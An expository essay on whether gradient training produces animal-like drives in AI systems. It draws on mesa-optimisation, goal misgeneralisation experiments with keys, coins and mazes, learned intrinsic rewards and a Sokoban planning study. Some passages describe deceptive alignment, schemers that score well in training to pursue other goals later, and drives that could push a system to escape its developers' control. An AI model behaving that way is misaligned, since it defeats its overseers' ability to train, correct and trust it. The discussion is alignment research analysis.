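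Mice that are both hungry and thirsty don't always put the same need first. In an experiment described by Stanford University (2023), Ethan Richman and colleagues gave such mice equal access to food and water. Some mice started with food and others with water, and then they switched back and forth at seemingly random times. According to The Transmitter, activity throughout the brain predicted a mouse's choice before it had been offered the options. In the researchers' model, random fluctuations in brain activity help switch the mouse between hunger and thirst. If the model is right, one need may dominate for a while even when a precise comparison would favour the other.

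Haig takes the effort that some choices require as a sign that people have no common scale for their options. However, a choice could be hard even with a common scale if two options had nearly the same value, or if the person was unsure how much each was worth.

An animal can compare its drives when it chooses, even if it doesn't learn from a single reward. Dulberg and colleagues' modular learner had four rewards, but it compared moves by the total for each move. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that an animal with several drives could still have a single reward, since a fixed formula can combine them. But it also describes goals that no single reward can fully capture. For example, an animal might do best under some constraint by foraging at random half of the time, but under any single reward there is always a best policy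 that involves no randomness. The paper also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors in predicting particular features of a reward, which doesn't fit the idea that they all carry the same signal.

### Lists of basic motives

If drives are separate, it should be possible to list them. Aunger and Curtis (2013) tried to do this for humans in *The Anatomy of Motivation*. They identified eight evolutionary needs that the human way of life creates and derived fifteen motives from them, including hunger, hoarding, curiosity and status.

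An animal that needs something may not have a drive devoted to it, because it can meet the need without one, as in Samuelson and Swinkels' example of courtship. People may likewise meet a need for status without a separate drive for it.

It is also unclear how finely to divide the list. If behaviors that are controlled separately count as separate drives, eating and hoarding are two drives in hamsters, and attraction to sweetness might be a third. Curiosity might have to be divided too. Sterelny doubts that the preferences people attribute to one another correspond even roughly to states of the brain. Spurrett disagrees, but the doubt is reasonable for a word like "ambition", which could cover a drive for rank, a learned liking for praise and a plan to earn more money.

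Inner conflict is also an unreliable guide to the number of drives. A comment on *Selection processes for subagents* points out that a possible future is too complicated to hold in mind all at once, so it can be attractive when a person attends to one aspect and unpleasant when they attend to another. Someone torn about a promotion might be thinking first of the salary and then of the longer hours, without having one drive for the job and another against it. The hamster experiments are better evidence of separate drives, because the experimenters could change one motivation and leave the other almost unchanged.

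## Whether gradient training meets the same conditions as natural selection

An AI system shaped by gradient training is a bounded agent too. It has a fixed number of parameters, limited time for each task and incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. If limits like these explain why animals have drives, training might give AI systems drives as well. The argument has four premises:

1. Some goods, such as information, help in nearly every training situation.
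2. The system can't cheaply work out what those goods are useful for each time.
3. Training can alter what the system pursues.
4. A stored want for a good costs less than the computation it replaces.

Training should therefore tend to produce stored wants for those goods.

Hubinger and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). The paper is about mesa-optimisers, which are trained networks that themselves search for actions that serve some objective. A mesa-optimiser whose objective was the one its trainers score it on would have to work out what furthers that objective in every situation. Training can spare it this work by giving it proxies to pursue instead, which Hubinger and colleagues call pre-computation. They give the example of a child who cares only about spreading its genes. The child would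 have no reason to avoid stubbing its toe until it realised that doing so would slightly reduce its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

Pre-computation works only if the link between the proxy and the real objective is fairly stable. The link does not have to be perfect, because the network can use the computation it saves to make better plans.

### What a check has to cost

A small example shows how the premises depend on one another. Suppose a software agent can read a project's documentation before changing the code. Reading takes time worth k points. It is useful in a share p of the training tasks, and is then worth b points. An agent that always reads gains pb − k on average. An agent that first works out whether reading would help, at a cost of c, and reads only if so, gains p(b − k) − c. Always reading is better when

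c > (1 − p)k.

If reading earns 10 points in the 90 per cent of tasks where it is useful, but loses 2 points every time, checking first whether it will be useful is worthwhile only if the penalty for checking is less than 0.2 points.

| What the agent does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Always reads | 7.00 |
| Checks first, at no cost and without mistakes | 7.20 |
| Checks first, at a cost of 0.3 | 6.90 |
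| Checks first, at no cost, but skips 5 per cent of the useful documentation | 6.84 |

The more often a good is useful, the less there is to gain from checking whether it is useful in a given case. If reading helped in 99 per cent of tasks, a check that took more than 0.02 points off the score would lose more than it gained. Even a check with no penalty can lower the score if it is sometimes wrong.

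However, an agent that always reads may do so because it remembers that reading usually helps, not because it wants to read for its own sake. The premise that a stored want takes less computation than working out what to do leaves this possibility out, since a remembered conclusion takes as little computation to use as a want. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris make a related point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025): a system with a distant goal can also use fast rules of thumb. It must know when to override those rules to behave differently from a system that has the corresponding wants. An agent that had only remembered that reading helps would stop reading a project's documentation if it learned that the documentation was fictitious, but an agent with a drive to read might continue.

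### Which goods help in most training tasks

Engineers choose the training tasks, so they partly decide which goods are useful. In *AI Goals Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers what an imagined system called Agent-3 might want. Agent-3 might develop curiosity and a drive to accumulate resources, because learning important things and having resources are often useful. It might also develop something like boredom, because highly repetitive situations are often traps.

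There is a stronger case that training would produce a drive for curiosity than a drive to hoard. Agent-3 trains mostly on short tasks such as maths puzzles and coding challenges, and only a tiny part of its training is on tasks that take a week. Gathering information can help even in a short task, but anything saved by the end of one puzzle may be worthless in the next. A squirrel, by contrast, can eat its stored nuts in winter. Stored resources would matter more in long projects, or in games where players build up supplies.

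Rank is useful only where there are rivals. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, traces the drive for dominance and power to the ruthless competition of natural selection. It reports that optimists about AI think the analogy with evolved creatures does not hold for AI in this respect. A network that solves puzzles alone has no rivals, so its training does little to reward seeking rank. Training would reward it more if the network had to compete with others for scarce goods.

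If a good always helps, training rewards a system equally whether it wants the good for its own sake or only as a means. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in a world where nothing else turns on the lamp. A system that wants light and a system that wants to press the button will behave identically. A process that selects systems by their behaviour will therefore score both the same, even though the reward arrives only when the lamp comes on, which is evidence that the lamp is what matters.

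Engineers could separate the two by sometimes disconnecting the lamp. But they would also need a suitable test for every other goal that fits the training equally well and is easier to reach. If goals with longer descriptions are harder to reach, the number of rival goals to rule out can grow exponentially with the length of the intended goal's description, since there are about a thousand possible descriptions of ten bits and about a million of twenty.

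Many of those rival proxies would be unrelated to generally useful goods. Kokotajlo gives this as an argument against expecting drives for knowledge or resources in particular, since they are only a few of the many possible proxies. A system trained on thousands of video games might instead want score counters to go up. If someone later added a counter to its office software, it might neglect its work to raise the score.

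### Knowing what things are for

A young squirrel has never seen a winter and nobody can tell it about one. A language model, in contrast, is trained to carry out tasks only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of human writing. That writing includes a great deal about what food, money and software documentation are for.

Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation of drives applies differently to language models, because pretraining can give a model much of the knowledge about nutrition that selection could not build into an animal. They estimate that a couple of dozen pages could describe basic grammar fairly completely, whereas a summary of what people know about nutrition would run to thousands. They think even that summary would probably guide us less well than our tastes do.

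Pretraining brings a system closer to the complete understanding that, on this account, would make drives unnecessary, but it leaves gaps. For example, a coding agent may know what documentation is for but not how often one company's documentation is out of date. Pretraining should therefore reduce the need for drives most when they are directed at goods that people have written about, and least when success depends on peculiarities of the training tasks.

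Pretraining also gives AI systems concepts of the goal. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who use natural selection as a warning about AI. Carlsmith argues that natural selection could not have made humans motivated by genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it. AI systems, by contrast, plausibly acquire concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early in training. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that acquiring the concept early makes it more likely to shape the system's motives.

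The order in which abilities develop may also matter because gradient training improves a network in small steps. Hubinger and colleagues point out that pursuing a proxy requires information about how actions affect the proxy, and that pursuing the real objective through the proxy also requires information about how the proxy affects the objective. Training would therefore tend to produce the simpler pursuit of the proxy alone first. Yudkowsky gives a similar account of animals, in which reward came long before reasoning. A language model, however, already has much of the knowledge that links means to ends when reinforcement learning starts.

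But pretraining could also be a source of drives. Human writing is full of people who want knowledge, money and rank, and Kokotajlo notes that current systems seem to absorb goals from their training data to some extent. A model might behave as if it had a drive because it imitates people who do. Human evolution and culture would then explain the behavior, and the model's own limits would have little to do with it.

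### Longer reasoning and the price of it

Many language models now reason at length before they act, which makes it easier to work out whether a good is worth pursuing. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this effect when they argued that a network that can save and recall intermediate results has more time for its computations. Memory that lasts from one task to the next would help further. If a check lowers the agent's score by 0.3 points but the agent can use the answer in ten tasks, the loss is 0.03 points per task, well below the limit of 0.2 in the example. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described networks that keep such information between episodes as completely hypothetical.

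However, more reasoning doesn't always reduce the need for drives. In the planning experiment by Sorg and colleagues, an added reward was most helpful to agents that could plan ahead, but not far enough. It didn't help agents that couldn't plan at all or those that could plan far enough.

Reasoning also takes time and money, so engineers may penalise a system for using too much of it. Suppose they deduct a thousandth of a point per word, and the software agent needs 300 words to decide whether to read the documentation. The agent then loses 0.3 points for deciding and scores lower than an agent that always reads, which it would have outscored without the penalty.

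Hubinger and colleagues argued that a penalty on computing time makes training less likely to produce a network that does its own searching, because using answers already worked out in training is quicker. But if such a network does arise, they argued, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue proxies. They discussed computing time in general and offered no experiment, so it is unclear how strongly a penalty on written reasoning would favor proxies. Such a penalty would also encourage the system to rely on remembered conclusions, which are as quick to use as proxies.

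### What corresponds to natural selection

Hubinger and colleagues compare gradient training to natural selection and the trained network to the brain. In 2021, Steven Byrnes rejected this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's). He prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write.

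| In humans | In AI, on the usual comparison | In AI, on Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient training | Engineers writing the program |
| Learning during a lifetime | Anything the trained network learns while in use | Gradient training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained network behaves | How the trained network behaves |

Byrnes argues that engineers usually design things themselves rather than evolve them. The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of aeroplanes. Automated search is a good way to find algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as those that label images. It is poorly suited to finding learning algorithms, which rest on a few simple principles but take a lot of compute to run, and people have designed the successful ones themselves.

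If Byrnes is right, the reward function, which people choose, is the counterpart of an animal's inborn rewards. Gradient training would not create a new primary reward, just as a squirrel's experience doesn't create a new sense of taste. It would teach the system which things lead to reward, so any drives it produced would have to come from that learning. Byrnes doesn't infer that such systems would be safer, and expects controlling what they want to be very difficult whether training is compared to natural selection or to an animal's learning.

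Quintin Pope also objects to arguments from evolution. His *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution, so AI abilities need not do the same. A similar objection applies to arguments about what AIs will want. Natural selection could change people's wants only indirectly, through the genes that shape their brains, and people acquired many of their wants through experience. Gradient training changes an AI's network directly, as learning changes a human brain. Human lifetimes also provide billions of examples of what learning from reward produces, while the human species evolved only once.

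Even Kokotajlo, who takes the possibility of drives seriously, makes a comparison close to Byrnes's. He compares natural selection to a company trying out different models and training methods, and learning within a lifetime to gradient training. The argument for drives therefore doesn't depend on treating gradient training as a kind of evolution.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an important difference between natural selection and gradient training. Selection changes DNA, which only indirectly determines the structure of the brain. They call this an information funnel and suggest that it favours compact designs. For humans to want genetic fitness, their DNA would have had to specify a model of DNA and of everything that affects fitness, because early humans could not have learned such a model from what they saw. Food and pain are much easier to specify because the senses detect them directly.

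Gradient training sets a network's parameters directly, rather than through a small genome. A want combined with an ability to plan is a compact replacement for a long list of responses to particular situations. A large network may have room for the list, so it might end up with more habits and fewer wants than an animal has.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals that humans could have failed to adopt. It then restates the argument without goals, comparing evolution to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In this version, humans don't want to minimise their loss function, so AI systems won't want to minimise theirs. The human case, put this way, does show that selecting for something need not produce an agent that wants it, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

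Even if AI training resembles a human lifetime, it could still produce drives. Many people want money or an impressive job title, though nobody is born wanting either. *Two notions of a goal* holds that humans are born with very few states that they aim to bring about, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. This claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence on inborn tastes in animals, but most human ambitions may be learned this way.

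### What reward strengthens

*Two notions of a goal* also discusses the AI researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. Turner holds that training with reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward, but does not in general give a system the aim of getting reward. If a robot receives reward when it throws away litter, training strengthens whatever made the robot notice the litter and reach for it, even if the robot never thought about reward.

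The same process could strengthen the pursuit of means to a goal. If the robot usually finds litter by looking round a room first, training will also strengthen looking round. This supports the premise that training can change what a system pursues, but it leaves open whether the robot comes to want information or only forms a habit of turning its head. Language models complicate Turner's argument because pretraining already gives them information about reward. If a model reasons about how to get reward and then gets it, training could strengthen that reasoning too.

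Training might lose its influence over what a very capable system wants. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that cares about what happens after training, knows that training will change it if it scores badly, and expects that threat to end one day. Such a network has a reason to score well whatever it wants. They call this deceptive alignment. If two such networks wanted different things but scored equally well, training would not favour either set of wants. A drive for information could survive in such a system, but training would no longer select for it.

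### When a stored estimate becomes a drive

A value function stores how much a means is worth, as it did with the squirrel's oak. Suppose the software agent loses 2 points each time it reads documentation, but has learned that the information adds 9 on average. The documentation then becomes useless. If each attempt moves the estimate of 9 a tenth of the way towards zero, it falls to about 3.1 after ten attempts. After fifteen, it is below the 2 points lost by reading, so the agent stops.

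On this description, the agent has an estimate rather than a drive, because the number is a prediction of reward that experience can correct. But experience can correct it only while the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has a cut-off date acts but no longer learns after that date, while humans act and learn at the same time. If the documentation becomes useless after the cut-off, the estimate stays at 9 and the agent keeps reading, so it now has a drive by the test of whether behaviour persists without benefit.

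In many systems, the value function is a separate network that engineers no longer need after training. The policy remains, and training has already adjusted it towards the actions that the value function rated highly. If reading was one of those actions, the policy would still tend to read, but it would not contain a separate estimate of reading's value that could be corrected.

There are two reasons not to call every such leftover a drive. First, a language model can use new information without changing its parameters. If someone tells it that the documentation is fictitious, it may stop reading at once, which would suggest that it was reading as a means to something else. Second, some systems may keep learning while people use them. Byrnes expects AGI to do this, because what a human learns in the first few seconds of thinking about a problem can be essential to the next few.

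Continued training might not remove the want quickly, either. In the example, an agent that always reads loses (1 − p)k points per task compared with one that reads exactly when it should. That is 0.2 points if reading is useful in 90 per cent of tasks, and 0.002 if it is useful in 99.9 per cent. Such a small difference provides only a weak training signal. Training is therefore least likely to correct the stored value of the most reliably useful goods, unless engineers add tasks in which pursuing them is a mistake.

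### Several motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model leaves open which motives training will produce. In the behavioral selection model, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside the system that influences what it does. Patterns gain influence if they lead to behaviour that training rewards. Three kinds of motive can do equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or want to keep their influence over the system's behaviour once it is in use. "Fitness" here means success in training and deployment.
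- Schemers want something else in the long run, and do well in training so that they can pursue it later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower wants that together produce high reward.

A stored want for information would be part of a kludge. A schemer would also seek information, and probably power, but only as a means to something else. Since all three can behave identically in training, Mallen and Shlegeris look for other reasons that might favour one of them. Narrow wants let a system act quickly because it doesn't have to reason from a distant goal. But the system might need a great many of them, and they work badly in situations that none of them covers. Whenever the system meets a new kind of task and can see what would succeed, training will strengthen more general motives. Kludges are more likely if developers use only a few kinds of reward, since one want for each kind could then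 be enough.

In their model, a means can also become an end. A schemer that only pursues reward during training never uses the part of itself that refers to its original goal. That part might gradually disappear, leaving a system that wants reward for its own sake. A system that sought information or resources for a further end could likewise come to want them for their own sake if it never had to give them up for that end. Carlsmith mentions an intrinsic drive towards power or survival as one possible explanation for some misbehaviour in current systems.

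Forecasters disagree about how likely such outcomes are. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave chances of 50, 80 and 50 per cent that proxies or generally useful goals would feature prominently in what Agent-3 wants. These figures cover every kind of proxy, including score counters, so they are not forecasts of curiosity or hoarding. The three disagreed more about whether Agent-3 would want reinforcement, giving 50, 5 and 20 per cent. Eli Lifland, one of the three, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict that any particular guess is unlikely to be right.

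If training did produce a drive, its effects would depend on how easily the system could satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares unintended wants in AI to hunger, which selection gave humans and is now fairly cheap to satisfy. A drive becomes dangerous when the system's best way to satisfy it is to escape its developers' control. The system has less reason to escape if a small reward would satisfy the drive, but a drive to accumulate resources might never be satisfied.

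Mallen has since described what the behavioural selection model leaves out. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* uses status seeking and curiosity as examples of motives that selection favoured in at least some of our ancestors and that vary among people today. But Mallen attributes a huge amount of human motivation to culture, and expects AI motives to change during use as systems gain better memory and communicate more with one another. Reflection may matter even more. A system that noticed it was collecting information for no further purpose might decide to ignore the urge, as people resist the urge to put on fat before winter. It might instead decide that knowledge was worth having anyway.

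## Game-playing agents trained by gradient descent

In a simple video game, researchers can make an item useful throughout training, then make it useless and watch what the trained agent does. Keys suit this purpose because a key is useful only for what it opens. The agents in these experiments learned by gradient descent.

### Agents that collected too many keys

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached, used up one key for each chest it opened, and received reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

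In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. Koch and colleagues did not report how many keys the agent collected, but it earned much less reward in the test mazes than in the training mazes. The drop is only a rough measure of the harm, because the maximum reward in a maze depends on whichever is scarcer, keys or chests.

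Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because this goal gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. The argument about the effort of checking also applies, since every key in the training mazes was useful and an agent would have gained nothing by checking whether it needed another. Even in the test mazes, a short detour loses little reward by the standard used in training. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 50 steps late is still worth 95 per cent as much.

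The agent kept collecting keys when they brought no benefit, even though the screen showed how many keys it held and how few chests were left. It therefore passes two of the tests for a drive, but a habit would pass both too. The mazes differed every time, so the agent can't have been repeating a memorised route, but it could have learned many responses to the sight of a key, each of which moved it closer. Its attempts to reach the displayed keys fit this explanation, although an agent that wanted keys and mistook the display for more of them would do the same. Koch and colleagues say the agent had a goal only in the sense that describing it this way helps to predict what it does. They do not claim that the network searched for ways to get keys.

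An experiment with another game, CoinRun, came closer to separating a want from a habit. During training, the rewarded coin was always at the far right of the level. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent's value function gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Its policy was to move right, even though its value function was highest near the wall. The key-collecting agent also had a policy and a value function, so its policy could likewise have been a habit that no longer matched any stored estimate of what keys were worth.

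### Later experiments with keys and other objects

Including some mazes with surplus keys in training can stop agents from overvaluing keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, agents overvalued keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler game, a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish the cheese usually lay on, and it was enough to separate the two in 1 per cent of training mazes.

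Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent, as with the agent that always reads documentation. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal lowers them in only one maze in 1,000, training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible score may leave that goal in place.

As a remedy, the researchers kept choosing mazes in which the agent's score fell furthest short of the best possible score. When they calculated the best score exactly, their most flexible version worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 initially had surplus keys. When they estimated it from the best score the agent had achieved so far, the same version did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. An agent seldom does well by luck in a maze with few chests, so the estimate made its shortfall there look smaller than it was.

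An agent's learned preferences can also survive further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then trained most of them again with a different goal object. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

Brown and Young tested whether the choices were consistent by giving each object a score, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B was

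1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If object A scores 1 more than object B, and B scores 1 more than object C, an agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time and A over C 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly stable rankings of objects, including many that had never brought them reward.

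After the second stage, agents still valued the shape and colour of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. But the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent lost nothing by still wanting the old one. The experiment shows that a learned preference can last when training doesn't penalize it. It doesn't show that agents come to want something that is only a means to a goal, because they were rewarded for reaching these objects themselves.

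Keys can attract an agent even if it was trained mostly on text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to reach a goal in a grid. It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves still took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The figure doesn't measure how often the model made non-optimal moves, and some of those moves would have taken it towards the key by chance.

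### Reward functions learned by gradient

In these experiments, engineers chose the reward function and training changed only the agent's behaviour. Gradient training can also change the reward function, as natural selection does. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a way to do this while the agent is acting. A planning agent uses its reward function to choose actions, so slightly raising the reward for visiting a square makes the agent slightly more likely to go there. The method calculates this effect, combines it with information about which actions led to food, and adjusts the rewards to make those actions more likely.

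The forager agent was tested in three corridors. When it could see the worm from anywhere, adjusting the rewards helped only if the agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm. A recency reward was enough for an agent that planned three to five steps ahead to reach the best possible rate of eating, but not for one that planned fewer steps.

When agents could see the worm only on their own square, planning again hurt those with unadjusted rewards. Adjusting the rewards turned planning back into an advantage.

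The experiment also shows that the line between a drive and a habit depends on whether the agent plans. An agent that doesn't plan favours the action with the highest reward. If it gets a high reward for going left from a certain square, it tends to go left there, which we could equally well call a habit. An agent that plans will take different routes to the same rewarded square depending on where it starts, so the reward works like a want.

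Sorg and colleagues adjusted the rewards within a single life. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) matched evolution more closely in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* by using two nested loops, like the two searches in the optimal reward problem. In the inner loop, each agent starts with random behaviour and learns from the reward function over a lifetime of many games. In the outer loop, gradient training adjusts the reward function to increase the points agents score over their lifetimes.

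The points play the part of fitness. Let J be the points scored over a lifetime, θ the agent's policy and η the reward function. The outer loop uses the chain rule of calculus:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ × dθ/dη.

Suppose that raising the reward for unvisited squares by 0.01 makes the agent explore one more square per game, and that this adds 3 points over its lifetime. The outer loop therefore raises the reward.

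Natural selection acts only through differences in how well animals with different rewards reproduce, without calculating anything like dθ/dη. Calculating dθ/dη through thousands of updates would have taken Zheng and colleagues too much computation, so they did it through a limited number and used a value function to estimate the points the agent would score in the rest of its lifetime.

One of their worlds had four connected rooms and an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place for an agent's whole lifetime of 200 games but moved between lifetimes. The learned reward function came to reward agents for visiting new places until they found the goal, and then for going back to it. New agents learned faster with this reward function than with the points alone or with a standard novelty bonus, which kept distracting them after they had found the goal.

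In another world, the agent could collect three objects whose values changed between lifetimes. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that took one object per game and relied only on their average values would always choose C and score 0.25 per game on average. One that had tried both A and C could choose the better one and average about 0.40. The learned reward function made agents try A and C in the first few games, then return to whichever was worth more. It discouraged them from taking B.

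A third world added a key that was worth nothing itself but opened boxes containing the rewards. Agents that learned from the points alone never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward function fetched the key and then explored the boxes almost as well as possible. The outer loop had built the key's usefulness into the reward function, even though the key was only a means to the rewards.

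These agents pass the test of having a motivation before they could have learned its use. An agent that still acts randomly and has never found the goal already receives reward for visiting new places. The reward function is a neural network that receives the agent's whole history, so it can detect when exploration has stopped being useful, unlike the simple novelty bonus that made a bird try new bushes. When Zheng and colleagues restricted it to the current step, performance fell sharply. The agent seeks new places for their own sake, though the reward function does much of the case-by-case computation.

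Zheng and colleagues gave the same reward function to agents with different controls and to agents that used another learning algorithm, and the function still helped. Exploration remained as useful as before despite these changes. They could have tested whether the curiosity would persist when it was no longer useful by putting the agents in a world with no hidden goal.

The outer loop could change only the reward function, so everything it learned had to be stored there. When the researchers instead trained a network with memory to behave well across a whole lifetime, it scored higher than agents with the learned reward function. An agent can use knowledge stored in its behaviour at once, but each new agent has to learn from a reward function before the knowledge stored there helps it. The reward function had the advantage when the controls changed so that left and right were swapped, as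 were up and down. The inherited behaviour then worked badly, but new agents could still learn from the inherited reward.

### Exploration without a reward for it

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether an agent would learn to explore if rewarded only for success. They expected this to require that the same task recur, so that information stays useful, that the agent remember what happened before, and that training credit actions for rewards that come much later.

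The agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2, adapted to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. It always chose the action with the highest estimate. In one game it chose between three levers, each with its own chance of paying out. After every episode, the game had a 1 in n chance of resetting the levers, so a block with the same levers lasted n episodes on average. The other game, Frozen Lake, was a grid with holes to avoid and a goal to find. The results are scaled so that random play scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best behaviour scores 1.

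| Condition | Levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 30 episodes, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | not tested |
| No credit for later episodes | about the same | 0.41 |

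When the levers stayed the same for many episodes and the agent had a long memory, it scored higher than Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, which scored 0.61. It scored no better than random play when the levers changed after every episode or when its memory was too short. But a low score doesn't prove that an agent has stopped exploring. If the levers change after every episode, information from one episode is useless in the next, so even an agent that explored a lot would do badly.

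The agent explored the levers even when it got no credit for later episodes and so had no reason to try a lever to gain information. Its choices varied at first and settled down as it gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts think its estimates for unfamiliar levers behave like random guesses. If one lever is known to pay 60 per cent of the time, and the estimate for an untried lever is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the untried lever looks better 40 per cent of the time. As the agent gains experience, its estimates vary less and it settles on one lever.

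Thompson sampling makes such random guesses by design. Rentschler and Roberts did not prove that their network does something similar, but if they are right, its exploration is a side effect of uncertain estimates, not a drive or a calculation of what information is worth. Looking further ahead did help in Frozen Lake, where finding the goal takes many steps. Giving the network credit for rewards in later episodes raised its score from 0.41 to 0.67.

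The agents also had help with exploration. Rentschler and Roberts trained them on records of random actions and gave them some random experience at the start of each test. Some agents still never found the goal in Frozen Lake, and others wasted time walking into walls.

Agents may fail to learn to explore if exploring lowers their reward at first. Norman (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that in such cases, leading methods that train agents to maximise total reward over many episodes get stuck on policies that don't explore. Norman instead trained one policy only to explore and another only to exploit what the first had found. The first policy amounts to a drive for information that an engineer added because reward alone didn't produce exploration.

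In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, blocks of episodes ended at random, so the agents had no warning that information was about to become useless. An experimenter could test whether they would stop exploring if warned, by training them with a signal that marks the last episode of a block. An agent that explored only to earn more later should then choose the best lever it knew, while one with a drive to explore would still try unfamiliar levers.

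### Planning inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play from reward over 250 million moves. Its designers had given it no planning procedure and no model of how boxes move, but it had memory and processed each position three times before moving.

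To find out whether the network planned, Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They trained one probe to predict, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another to predict whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. These probes predicted far better than similar ones given only the position on the board. The network had therefore already computed much of what the agent would do.

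The predictions for the separate squares formed routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles it began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five turns, the planned routes became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

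A probe might read information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans directly. They designed puzzles in which the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one. Then they altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never", and the start of the long route read as the direction to take. As a control, they made random changes of similar size. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route.

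| Layer of the network changed | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans therefore help cause the agent's behaviour. They also developed together with its ability to use extra time to think. Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies whose plans were easiest to read also solved more puzzles when they had that time before moving.

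The box-pushing network is good evidence that gradient training can produce case-by-case computation. Moving a box to the middle of the board is useful in one puzzle and disastrous in another, and the network computed which boxes to move and where. It could also change its plans when walls appeared or disappeared, which never happened in training. A habit of pushing boxes in particular directions would not explain this.

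But an agent that plans still needs a goal. Changing the network's activity made the agent take a longer route, but it still put the boxes on the targets. The experiment doesn't show whether putting boxes on targets was a goal in itself or only a means to reward. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another kind of network and another game, but it is still unknown whether agents learn to plan in most environments.

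### Why the results differ

These games differ in how often the same means was useful. Every key in the original training mazes could open a chest, whereas in Sokoban the right push depends on the whole board. The best evidence that this matters comes from the rebuilt version of keys and chests, where ordinary training stopped producing agents that overvalued keys when enough of the mazes had surplus keys. The difficulty of checking whether a means was useful may also have mattered, but none of these experiments varied it while holding usefulness constant.

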